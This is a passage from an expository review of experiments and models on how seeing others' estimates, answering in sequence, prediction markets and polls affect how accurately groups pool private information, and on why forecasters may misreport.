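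The result is worse if the first two signals are wrong. The third agent's signal is correct, but the agent assigns only a 15.5% probability to the right answer. The fourth assigns it 3.3% and the fifth 0.1%, even though three of the five signals so far are correct. Each later agent is even more confident in the wrong answer, and no realistic signal could change the group's conclusion.

In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, signals ranged from worthless to almost conclusive. The tenth agent gave the truth a probability of 5% or less in 0.2% of runs with perfect reasoners and in 11% of runs with naive ones. Perfect reasoners can't do much worse than 0.2%. If they start at even odds, any given agent in the line has at most a 1 in 99 chance of reaching 99% confidence in the wrong answer, however it gets its information. Naive agents who become completely certain and are wrong 11% of the time have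 an average Brier score of about 0.11, which is better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50%. Under log loss, though, they do far worse than that forecaster.

New evidence doesn't always correct naive agents' mistakes. Eyster and Rabin also consider three naive agents who take turns indefinitely, each getting a new signal at every turn. Any of them would eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but together they can all become certain of the wrong answer because they count old announcements again faster than new signals arrive.

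Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker used a task that needed no knowledge of probability to test whether people reason this way. Each participant got a private whole number, saw the earlier participants' entries, and tried to enter the sum of all the private numbers so far, including their own. When participants moved one at a time, 75% correctly added their number to the last entry, and most of the rest overcounted. The damage was slight, as participants earned 76% of the maximum and would have earned 71% if they had ignored everyone else.

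The result changed when four people moved at once. Each person in the second group should enter the sum of the first group's four numbers and their own. The second group's entries together then contain the first group's numbers four times, so a participant in the third group has to add up those entries and subtract three times the sum of the first group's. About 35% of third-group participants did some subtracting, and about 10% did in later groups. The rest counted the early numbers repeatedly. Later entries should have given the early numbers a weight of 1, but nine of the ten estimated weights were between 3.0 and 19.6. In most games the entries ended up about ten times too far from the starting point, and participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone else. Iterated polls and discussions in rounds have the same structure.

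Full naivety is too strong an assumption for either version. In the single line, people who added correctly outnumbered the naive, who added every earlier entry, by 14 to 1. With four at a time, the naive were ahead by only 3 to 2. But a minority of overcounters was enough to spoil the entries that everyone else relied on. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, also found that people pay too little attention to correlation between the signals they receive.

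Weizsäcker finds that people follow others too little. Eyster and Rabin argue that this is consistent with all of the above, because a person can give the crowd too little weight relative to their own signal and still give its early members too much weight relative to its later ones. In the long run the second error matters more. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) add that in nearly every setting a rational person would imitate only to a limited extent, and that the reasoning needed to discount the redundancy fully seems unrealistic.

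### Staying too close to a shown number

An agent should move towards a number it has seen if the number carries information, and it is anchored if it moves further than that information justifies. Suppose an agent's own estimate has a typical error of 10 points, and it then sees a published estimate with an independent typical error of 20. The best weighted average weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the published estimate a weight of 20%, so an agent that gives it 50% is anchored.

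Now suppose three agents, with independent errors of their own, all see the same published estimate, and somebody averages their answers.

| Weight on the published estimate | Expected squared error of each agent | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.3 |
| 20%, the best for each agent | 80 | 37.3 |
| 50%, anchored | 125 | 108.3 |

Anchoring makes everything worse and more than triples the error of the average. Agents who respond correctly improve their own forecasts but still make the average slightly worse. Averaging cancels their separate errors, but it can't cancel the published estimate's error, which all three now share. With *n* agents who each respond correctly, the published estimate improves the average only if its squared error is less than one agent's squared error divided by *n* − 2. For three agents, the published estimate has to be more reliable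 than any one of them. For ten, its squared error has to be less than an eighth of one agent's. An aggregator who knew the published estimate and the weight each agent gave it could subtract its influence, but that weight is hard to know when agents are anchored.

An experimenter has to vary how reliable the shown number is to detect anchoring. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, describe a market experiment by Ackert, Church and Gillette (2004) that did this. Traders overreacted to public information of low reliability and underreacted to highly reliable information. They evidently adjusted for reliability, but not enough, so unreliable numbers misled them and they made too little use of reliable ones.

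A market price can also keep people from responding to evidence. In *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) had eight people trade an asset that would pay either one dollar or nothing. Eight signals arrived over nine trading periods. Each signal was right two times in three, and only one trader saw it. Prices quickly settled on a value that had no correlation with the evidence. That value differed between sessions, but within a session it persisted even when a new asset replaced the old one. Showing each signal to two traders made no difference. Prices began to reflect the evidence only when half the traders saw each signal.

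These episodes, which Shachat and Srinivasan call price cascades, don't fit the cascade model well because prices could move in small steps and informed traders often traded soon after receiving their signals. The episodes look more like anchoring on an arbitrary price, although the uninformed traders may have been unable to tell which trades were based on information.

### Less reason to look

Announcements can also reduce the amount of evidence that anyone collects in the first place. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if market prices revealed everything traders knew, nobody would have a reason to trade on private information or bring any to the market. Diamond (1985) extended this to public information with a model in which fewer traders pay for a private signal as free public information improves.

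Middeldorp and Rosenkranz turned Diamond's model into a laboratory experiment to study central bank announcements. In each of six sessions, 16 to 20 people traded an asset whose payout averaged 200 units, with a standard deviation of 70. Everyone saw a free public signal of the payout, and the signal's standard deviation varied between 1 and 90. Before trading, each person could also buy a private signal with a standard deviation of 40 for about 1% of the expected value of their asset holdings.

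| Standard deviation of the public signal | Traders who bought a private signal | Average error of public information alone | Average error of the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69% | 44.1 | 34.3 |
| 30 | 53% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 19% | 7.9 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 20% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.8 | 8.1 |

The traders had good reason to stop buying private signals. With the vaguest public signal, a private signal cut the standard deviation of a trader's estimate from 55 to 32. With a public signal of 10, it cut it only from 9.9 to 9.6. But the private signals had separate errors, so if 18 traders had each bought one, pooling them with the public signal would have cut the standard deviation to 6.8. Nobody paid the traders for this benefit to the group.

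The public signal strongly crowded out the buying of private signals, but the effect on accuracy was much less clear. Prices became more accurate overall as the public signal improved, and their error rose only as its standard deviation fell from 30 to 10, the range where buying fell most sharply. In Diamond's model, as Middeldorp and Rosenkranz apply it, better public information makes prices less accurate whenever some traders buy private signals and others don't, so the model would predict falling accuracy across the whole table.

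Even the rise between 30 and 10 wasn't statistically significant across all six sessions. It became significant when Middeldorp and Rosenkranz left out the first session, but that was the only session without the effect. In the three sessions with the most experienced traders, it was significant for the price at which trading settled but not for the average price. Prices were also less accurate than the sharper public signals partly because the experimenters varied the supply of the asset at random, which moved prices independently of any crowding out.

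There is better evidence that private signals made prices more accurate. With the quality of the public signal held constant, prices had smaller errors when more traders had bought private signals, and this relationship was significant. An aggregator might still recover evidence distorted by double counting and anchoring if someone kept the original forecasts, but it cannot recover a signal that nobody bought.

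## What happened when people were shown one another's estimates?

Experimenters who hand out artificial signals can work out how much weight to give each announcement. Nobody can do that for questions like the number of murders in Switzerland or a company's next quarterly profit, so researchers compare people's estimates with the truth before and after they see what others said. Individuals' estimates usually become more accurate. The group's combined estimate sometimes becomes more accurate and sometimes less, and researchers mostly disagree about why.

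### Converging without improving

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Everyone answered each question five times in a private cubicle, and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, a chart of everybody's earlier estimates on two others, and no estimates from others on the remaining two. With 12 groups, each condition had 24 trials.

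The group's answer depends on how the estimates are averaged. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the plain average of the first estimates was 2,644, because a few people guessed far too high. Across all questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21.3% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back. It gave 132 for the population density and beat the individual estimates 77.1% of the time.

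Seeing others' estimates sharply reduced the spread of the group's answers but did not significantly change the error of the geometric mean. It also left the truth closer to the edge of the group's range. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues sorted the 12 estimates and counted how many they could remove from each end, the same number from both, before the rest no longer enclosed the truth. Showing the estimates lowered this count by about one. The students also became more confident.

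The group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues think this was an accident of their questions. The geometric mean was a little below the truth on all six, and the plain average that students saw was far above the truth, so seeing this misleading number moved their estimates in the right direction. With different questions, it could have moved them away from the truth. With only 24 trials of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect in either direction.

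Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, read the same data more favourably. Individuals' estimates improved when they saw other people's, they earned more, and their confidence rose along with their rewards. Rauhut and the rest of the original team (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, didn't dispute the improvement, which follows from the error identity when estimates converge and the group's error stays the same. But the students didn't learn their earnings until after they had stated their confidence, so the rewards can't explain the rise in confidence.

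Farrell's finding is the one that matters to a student who wants a better answer. The reply concerns an outsider who sees a panel of confident experts with somewhat different views and concludes that the truth must lie in between. That inference is reasonable from the first round of estimates but poor from the fifth. In this experiment, someone who receives only the group's average is no worse off, but someone who treats the spread of opinions as a measure of uncertainty will be overconfident.

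### When accurate people hold their ground

The null result surprised Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, who wrote in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) that earlier research on iterated polls had found statistical feedback helpful. Another reanalysis of the Zurich data gave a reason to expect improvement. According to Becker's *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), Madirolas and de Polavieja found that students whose estimates were closer to the truth revised them less after seeing other people's. Their paper, *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015), proposes using this resistance to improve group estimates.

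People don't need to know who is accurate for this to help. In the earlier example, the estimates were 40, 60 and 80, the truth was 50, and the average stayed at 60 when everyone moved halfway towards it. If the two people who are off by 10 instead move only a quarter of the way, and the person who is off by 30 moves three quarters, the new estimates are 45, 60 and 65. Their average is 56.7, so the group's squared error falls from 100 to 44. If the person at 80 moves a quarter of the way and the other two move three quarters, the estimates are 55, 60 and 75, with an average of 63.3 and a squared error of 178.

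Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how seeing peers' estimates affects a group's accuracy. They randomly assigned online participants to control groups or to one of two kinds of network. In decentralized networks, everyone saw the estimates of the same number of peers. In centralized networks, a few people's estimates were visible to far more of the group than anyone else's. Participants gave three estimates for tasks such as counting the gumballs in a jar, and could earn up to $10 for accuracy. The group's average became more accurate in decentralized networks. In centralized networks it was as likely to get worse as to get better, and in the control groups it got slightly worse, if it changed at all.

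In the three-person example, the network would be centralized if two people saw only the third's estimate and the third saw the average of the other two estimates. If everyone then moved halfway towards what they saw, the result would depend on who was at the centre.

| Estimate of the person at the centre | New average | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 25 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 65 | 225 |

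If the person at the centre of the network is a random member of the group, the expected squared error is 117, compared with 100 if nobody had seen anyone else's estimate, because the network gives the central person's error twice the weight of each other member's.

Pilgrim and Becker give an exact formula for this, assuming that everyone repeatedly moves to a fixed weighted average of what they see. The shift in the group's average, in standard deviations of the first estimates, equals the unevenness of people's influence (its standard deviation divided by its mean) multiplied by the correlation between influence and the size of the estimate. With the person at 80 in the centre, the influences are 25%, 25% and 50%, the unevenness is 0.35 and the correlation is 0.87. The standard deviation of the first estimates is 16.3, and multiplying the three numbers gives the shift of 5 in the table.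 The average doesn't move if everyone has the same influence or if influence is uncorrelated with people's estimates.

Pilgrim and Becker then distinguish two reasons why people's influence might be correlated with their estimates. "Calibration" means that accurate people have more influence, and "herding" means that people whose estimates are near the average do. The group becomes more accurate if calibration outweighs herding, but too much calibration can hurt. The most accurate member may still be less accurate than the group's average, and a group that defers to that person loses the benefit of errors cancelling out. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't measure calibration or herding in the six sets of experiments they reanalysed, because they couldn't determine each person's influence from the data. The theory explains the pattern well, but no one has yet tested its account of calibration and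 herding directly on those data.

*Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, a National Geographic article, describes a guessing study in which seeing random earlier guesses made the crowd less accurate, but the median recovered when people saw the best guess so far. The experimenters could give accurate people more influence because they knew the answer. No one can do this for forecasters, because the best forecast can't be identified until the outcome is known.

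Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues dispute that it can be judged alone. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The Zurich questions suggest why. The plain average there was less accurate than the individual estimates nearly four times in five, so a decentralized group that converged on it would usually have done worse than by following one random member. This problem probably matters less for probability forecasts, which can't exceed 100%, than for guesses about quantities with no upper limit.

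### Hiding forecasts on Estimize

The best evidence from real forecasting comes from Estimize, a website where analysts, private investors and students forecast companies' earnings per share. Until late 2015, anyone who opened a company's page could see the current average and every earlier forecast. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's logs to see who had looked at these before forecasting. Their sample had 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users, covering 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015.

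Users who had looked at others' estimates were individually more accurate, by 0.3 to 0.7 cents a share depending on the statistical controls. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts separately for each announcement, the average of those who hadn't looked was more accurate 59% of the time. The forecasts of users who had looked were closer together, which more than cancelled the gain in individual accuracy.

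People who know little may be the ones who look at others' forecasts, so Da and Huang persuaded Estimize to run an experiment in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made their own. These "blind" users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with the nearest forecast in the sequence from a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs.

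Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents a share, and the non-blind forecasts had an 11% lower standard deviation. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth in 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this, though a sign test gives about 0.02. The evidence that hiding forecasts helped is therefore decent but far from overwhelming.

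Blind users could revise their estimates once the site restored the page, so the same people can be compared before and after. In the pilot's 13 announcements, the blind average was more accurate than the revised average ten times and less accurate twice, with one tie. Da and Huang describe these findings as so compelling that Estimize changed its whole platform. But in eight of the ten cases where the blind average was better, the difference was less than half a cent a share, while on Gilead the revised average was better by almost three cents. The errors that Da and Huang list for the 13 companies average 22.9 cents a share both before and after revision. The pilot is good evidence that revising made the average worse more often than better, but it is not evidence of a loss in accuracy large enough for an investor to notice.

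Estimize began hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Over the next four quarters, its average forecast beat Wall Street's average 64.1% of the time, up from 56.7% for the same 1,641 stocks in the earlier period. This comparison has no control group, and other things about the site may have changed. The gain was smallest for stocks with more than 30 forecasts, where it wasn't significant at the 5% level.

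### Why order matters

The Zurich students all gave their first estimates at the same time, whereas Estimize users arrived one after another, and most who looked at the page did so before committing to a number. A simple model shows how much this timing can matter.

Suppose ten people have equally good, independent private estimates. The first announces their estimate, and each later person announces a forecast halfway between their own estimate and the average of the earlier announcements. Everyone after the first person benefits, because their forecast has at most half the expected squared error of their private estimate. But the first person's estimate gets 35% of the weight in the final average and the tenth person's gets 5%, so that average is only as accurate as the average of 5.7 independent estimates. If all ten had announced their private estimates together and then moved halfway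 to the average, each would have benefited and the average would not have changed.

A queue therefore works like a centralized network, with the earliest forecasters at the centre. Da and Huang found signs of this. An early bias was more likely to survive into the final average when more of the late forecasters had looked at the page. Forecasts by the most-viewed users also pulled later ones towards them, although these users were no more accurate than others. The results also suggest that overconfidence can be useful, because users gave their own information more weight than was best for their own accuracy, which kept more of that information in the average.

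Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, found the same split between individuals and groups when people chose between two answers one after another. When people could see how many of their predecessors had chosen each answer, their individual choices became more accurate, but majorities were wrong more often.

### Groups that talk

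Most of these studies let people exchange only numbers or choices. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions. People answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

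Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, replicated this online with 500 people in chat groups of four. Averaging the answers of eight groups (32 people) gave a smaller error than averaging the first estimates of 32 individuals. The groups' answers had a normalized error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first estimates. Individuals also improved more on questions they had discussed than on those they hadn't.

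A group could beat its own average just by discarding an absurd guess, so the size of the gain doesn't prove that anyone reasoned well. To find out what the groups did, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had ten people rate each conversation. Some groups mostly combined their initial numbers. Others broke the problem down, for instance by treating the Eiffel Tower as a building of 100 storeys at about 3.5 metres each. These groups ended up more accurate, although their members had been no more accurate at the start. Higher ratings for this strategy went with smaller errors, but the correlation was modest (−0.20).

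A second experiment, with 240 people, tested the cause. Groups told to break the problem down beat groups told to combine their first guesses. In a third, with 160 people, breaking the problem down helped groups working together more than individuals working alone. The gain doesn't seem to depend on accurate members dominating, because in the first experiment members at each level of accuracy sent about a quarter of the messages. Discussion apparently let these groups reach an estimate that no member had started with, which is hard to do by exchanging numbers.

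### Comparing the results

| Study | Own estimate first? | What people saw | Individuals | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | The average or everyone's estimates | Better | No significant change |
| Becker and colleagues, decentralized | Yes | Equal numbers of peers | Better | Better |
| Becker and colleagues, centralized | Yes | Mainly a few central people | Depended on the group | As often worse as better |
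| Da and Huang, main experiment | No | The average and all earlier forecasts | Better | Worse in 60% of cases |
| Frey and van de Rijt | No | Counts of earlier choices | Better | Worse |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | Yes | A group chat | Better | Better |

The group got clearly worse only in the two studies where people saw others' estimates before committing to their own. That may not explain the whole difference, because Estimize users were making forecasts with varied private information, while people in the other studies were mostly answering trivia questions. The Estimize pilot, in which people did commit first, also produced slightly worse averages in most cases. Still, the arithmetic of answering in sequence gives a reason to expect the difference, and collecting everyone's first estimate takes little effort.

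Individual gains are much more reliable than group gains. Pilgrim and Becker found that people who revised after seeing numbers in a decentralized network, or after open discussion, were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in trials where the group got worse. In centralized networks where the group got worse, people who revised were no more likely to improve than to get worse. Pilgrim and Becker also checked whether communication hurts the most skilled people, judging each person's skill by their other answers so that one lucky guess wouldn't count as expertise. The most accurate quarter were also significantly more likely to improve than to get worse, and no quarter gained noticeably more than another, though sorting people into quarters may hide a few genuine experts.

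The favourable results for exchanging numerical estimates depend on accurate people changing their answers less than others do, and Becker warns that this may not happen with yes-or-no beliefs. Confidence tends to go with accuracy in numerical estimates, but on yes-or-no questions it seems to do so only when the majority is already right. When the majority is wrong, the people who keep their answers may be the ones who are wrong. Becker found no experiment that tested this for a simple exchange of opinions in which everyone first answers alone.

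## Do polls or markets pool private information better, and do participants report honestly?

In most of the experiments on estimates, people had nothing to gain by misstating what they thought, but traders and professional analysts often do. A trader may withhold a fact until it is worth more, and an analyst may report a safe number instead of an honest one. Anyone who sets up a market or an iterated poll therefore affects how much private information participants reveal, both by choosing what they see of one another's beliefs and by choosing what earns them money.

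### One trade under a market scoring rule

In an ordinary market every buyer needs a seller, so three or four people may hardly trade at all. Paying people directly under a proper scoring rule works even with one forecaster. But Hanson (2003) observed in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that this leaves the sponsor with several differing estimates and no consensus. His market scoring rule keeps one public probability that anyone can change. Once the outcome is known, each person who changed it earns the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced.

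In a logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from *q* to *x* earns *b* × ln(*x*/*q*) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not. The sponsor chooses *b*, the liquidity, which scales every gain and loss. For example, if *b* is 100 and a trader who believes the probability is .75 moves the price from .50 to .75, she gains about 40.5 if the event happens and loses about 69.3 if it does not. Given her belief, her expected gain is about 13.1.

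| Trader moves the price to | Earns if the event happens | Earns if it does not | Expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 18.2 | −22.3 | 8.1 |
| .75 | 40.5 | −69.3 | 13.1 |
| .90 | 58.8 | −160.9 | 3.8 |
| .95 | 64.2 | −230.3 | −9.4 |

A trader who believes the probability is .75 maximizes expected profit by moving the market price to .75. Expected profit is 100 times the amount by which the trade lowers the trader's expected log loss, and that loss is lowest when the price equals the probability the trader believes.

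If a second trader then moves the price from .75 to .90 and the event happens, the second trader earns 18.2. Together the two have earned 58.8, the same as one trader would earn by moving the price straight from .50 to .90. The sponsor's total payment therefore depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade, and it cannot exceed 69.3 if the price starts at .50. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* adds that a trader who thinks only about the current move will post exactly what they believe, given their own evidence and every earlier move.

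### Three students and four mechanisms

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared the market scoring rule with three other mechanisms, using groups of three inexperienced Caltech undergraduates. The numbers below come from that presentation. The published paper, *Prediction Markets* (Healy, Linardi and colleagues, 2010), also concludes that an iterated poll beats the usual kind of market when information is complex.

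In the easy problem, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the coin, and the group had to forecast the next flip. If the group had seen two heads in nine flips altogether, the full-information forecast would be a 27% chance of heads.

The hard problem used three coins in a hidden order. One landed heads 20% of the time and the other two 40%, and one of the 40% coins matched the 20% coin two times in three. Each student saw three, five or seven rows, each with one flip of every coin, and the group had to forecast the next row, which had eight possible outcomes.

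| Mechanism | How a student acts on a belief | Distance from full-information forecast, 2 outcomes | Same, 8 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | Trades a security for each outcome with the other students | .262 | .696 |
| Pari-mutuel | Buys tickets on outcomes, as at a racetrack | .295 | .605 |
| Market scoring rule | Moves the public probabilities | .419 | .527 |
| Iterated poll | States all the probabilities five times, seeing the group's average after each round | .266 | .418 |

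With two outcomes, the distance is twice the average error in the probability of heads, so the double auction and the poll were both off by about 13 percentage points on average. None of the differences in the two-outcome column is significant at the 5% level. With eight outcomes, the poll was clearly closer than the double auction and the pari-mutuel. It was also closer than the market scoring rule, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

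Healy and colleagues give four reasons for the poll's success, one of which is that everyone in a poll earned the same amount, based on how good the final average was, so no student could profit by misleading the others. The researchers counted students who first moved away from the full-information forecast and then towards it, as someone hiding evidence would. There were 14 in the double auction, 12 in the pari-mutuel, 5 under the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll. Some may just have been confused.

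A second reason is that the experimenters subsidized the poll and the market scoring rule with 26 to 35 cents per student per period, which gave everyone an incentive to take part. In a double auction, traders' winnings come from one another, and perfect reasoners who trade only for profit should refuse every offer, because the offer suggests that the other side knows something. In the pari-mutuel, nobody bought a ticket in 9 of the 32 periods with eight outcomes. The comparison therefore isn't quite like for like, since the two best mechanisms for the hard problem were the two that were subsidized.

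The double auction also divided the students' attention among too many securities. Trades per minute fell from 5.0 to 2.6 when the number of outcomes rose from two to eight, and nearly half of the trades were in the two busiest securities. Students even missed probabilities they could have worked out without private evidence. Three tails had a 32% chance and three heads about 5%, whatever the order of the coins, yet the double auction was further from these two figures than any other mechanism. In a poll, by contrast, each student has to report a probability for all eight outcomes.

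Finally, averaging reduces the effect of one bad forecast. In the eight-outcome polls, the last student's report was worse than average in 21 of the 32 periods, but the group's forecast was worse than average in only 8. Under a market scoring rule, the last trader's number is the group's forecast, so one confused student trading last can ruin it.

Sharing the payment does not ensure that each member reports honestly. Suppose Alice is sure that the pooled evidence supports 70%, and she expects the other two members to state 55% in the last round. Her best report is 100%, which brings the average to 70%. In theory, everybody could also treat the announcements as noise, so that nobody has a reason to make an informative one. In a group of 100, a member who works hard on a forecast gets only a hundredth of the benefit.

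The poll's win is less impressive than the table suggests. Healy and colleagues also compared each mechanism with the prior implied by the coins' known properties. With eight outcomes, the poll beat the prior in 31% of periods, the market scoring rule in 25% and the double auction in none. In most periods, then, the group would have done better to use the prior and ignore its members' private information. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Each mechanism had only four groups in each problem, which is too few for a rank test on groups to reach the reported p < 0.001. The test must therefore have treated repeated periods with the same three students as separate observations.

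McKelvey and Page's subjects came much closer to the full-information forecast using a similar poll on a simpler problem, so the difficulty of the inference probably matters at least as much as the mechanism.

### How much private information reaches a price

The classic evidence for markets comes from Plott and Sunder's 1988 experiment. A security's value depended on which of three states had occurred. The experimenters told some traders one of the two states that had not occurred and told the rest the other, so the traders could identify the true state only by combining their information. In two of the three kinds of market, prices moved close to what someone with all the information would have paid.

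Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated Plott and Sunder's key markets and found much weaker support for pooling. Their published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), combined two features that Plott and Sunder had used separately: traders could buy a separate claim on each state, and each claim paid every trader the same amount. These markets pooled information reliably. Many prediction markets have both features, but Corgnet and colleagues conclude that pooling is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Forsythe and Lundholm found in 1990 that pooling is more likely when traders have used the same market before and all know how the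 security pays.

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, used many market experiments in which they knew exactly what each trader had seen. They estimated that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than 50% of the private information. Such a price will look well informed to anyone who checks it against public facts, even though it omits most of the private information a market is supposed to add.

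Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave people different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's value, and found that prices in a double auction were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of individual forecasts. This seems to contradict Healy and colleagues, but Palan and colleagues had people trade one asset rather than eight, and compared the market with plain averages rather than with a poll in which people learn from each round. When people hold different pieces of one calculation, a plain average can be far from the answer even if every forecast is sensible.

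Averages can also count shared evidence too often. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* describes a mechanism that collects reports from small groups, identifies the information that several members share, and subtracts the excess before combining the reports. In the laboratory it beat both a market and the best individual member. It relies on people being able to tell which of their evidence is private, which is easy when they draw marbles from an urn but hard when they follow the news.

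The largest comparisons outside the laboratory come from a multi-year tournament on geopolitical questions. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to prediction polls, where people stated probabilities and could update them, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the combined probability. That adjustment typically pushes the average away from 50%, for the same reason that three agents who each forecast 67% from separate clues should together reach 89%.

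*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which also used data from a large, multi-year competition, found markets and team polls statistically tied. Forecasters' skill mattered more, as small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of less skilled ones in both systems. Markets with a logarithmic market scoring rule were more accurate than double auctions. A sponsor with good records of each forecaster's past performance can therefore probably do as well with a poll as with a market, but a market is the better choice for a sponsor who plans to take a plain average.

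### When waiting pays

A trader who posts .75 can be counted on to believe it only if they don't expect to trade again. A trader who does expect to trade again may do better by staying quiet, depending on how the traders' evidence is related.

Suppose a product will launch on time only if Alice's team and Bob's team both finish, and each has a 50% chance. The price starts at .25, liquidity is 100, and each person knows only whether their own team will finish. Alice can trade first, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice's team will finish and she moves the price to .50 at once, she expects to earn 14.4. Bob then knows both facts and moves the price to 0 or 1, so she can earn nothing more. If she always waits, whatever she knows, Bob learns nothing from her not trading and moves the price to .50 or 0 based only on his own team. Half the time it goes to .50, and she then moves it to 1 and earns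 69.3, so she expects to earn 34.7 by waiting. If her team will be late, she also expects to earn 34.7 by waiting, compared with 28.8 by trading at once.

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a separate report on the same question, each report is right 70% of the time, and the price starts at .50. Alice trades at once because she expects to gain 8.2 that way and 6.9 by waiting, since Bob's trade will probably reduce the value of her report.

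Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) proved the general version for the logarithmic rule. If the traders' signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, like the two reports, honest trading is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by departing from it while the others are honest. Honest trading is not an equilibrium when the signals are independent outright, like the news from the two teams. Traders therefore have a reason to hold back complementary evidence, which is already hard to pool through honest forecasts.

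A trader can go further and push the price the wrong way. Moving it from .50 to .30 and back loses nothing if nobody trades in between, because the gains and losses cancel. If somebody follows the false move, correcting it earns more. In the launch example, the price still reflects all the evidence after Alice's second trade, but if the market closed before then, her evidence would be lost. Chen and colleagues also show that in an open-ended market with independent signals, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information in a finite time.

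One remedy is to discount earnings more heavily with each later trade. If Bob still infers nothing from Alice's silence, she prefers to trade at once when the discount for waiting exceeds 17% if her team is late, or 58% if it will finish on time. Galanis's AI agents also trade repeatedly under a market scoring rule, so they have the same incentive to wait.

### Reputations and prizes

Analysts usually work for an audience that judges them by their forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analysed how this affects their honesty. Suppose everybody expects economic growth of 2%, and an analyst has private evidence pointing to 4% that is as reliable as the common view. The honest forecast is 3%. An audience that assumes the analyst is honest can infer the 4% evidence from this forecast, and will later judge the analyst by how close 4% was to actual growth. But the analyst's best guess is 3%,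 so the analyst would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 3%. An honest analyst with that evidence would forecast 2.5%, so this analyst reports 2.5%.

If the audience learns to expect analysts to shade their forecasts, the shading no longer misleads anyone. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasts are then unbiased but vague, because the analyst can credibly convey only roughly what the evidence shows, so some private information is still lost.

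Prizes, by contrast, can encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and whoever scores best wins a prize. If all of them state 70%, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them states 71% instead, that forecaster has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize, because they win whenever the event happens. The others have the same incentive to change their forecasts, and one stable result is that seven forecasters state 100% and three state 0%. Each then has a one-in-ten chance of the prize, and anyone who switches sides or goes back to 70% does worse.

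In that example the average is still 70%, although each individual forecast is useless. Exaggeration can even improve an average. Suppose many analysts in the growth example have separate evidence averaging 4%, and 4% is right. Their honest forecasts average only 3%, because each of them gives half the weight to the same common view. If they exaggerated to 3.5%, the average would be closer to the truth. Exaggeration helps much less when forecasters see one another's numbers, because a colleague who took 3.5% for an honest forecast would infer evidence pointing to 5%.

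Several payment rules remove these motives, each with a limit.

| Motive | Payment rule that removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
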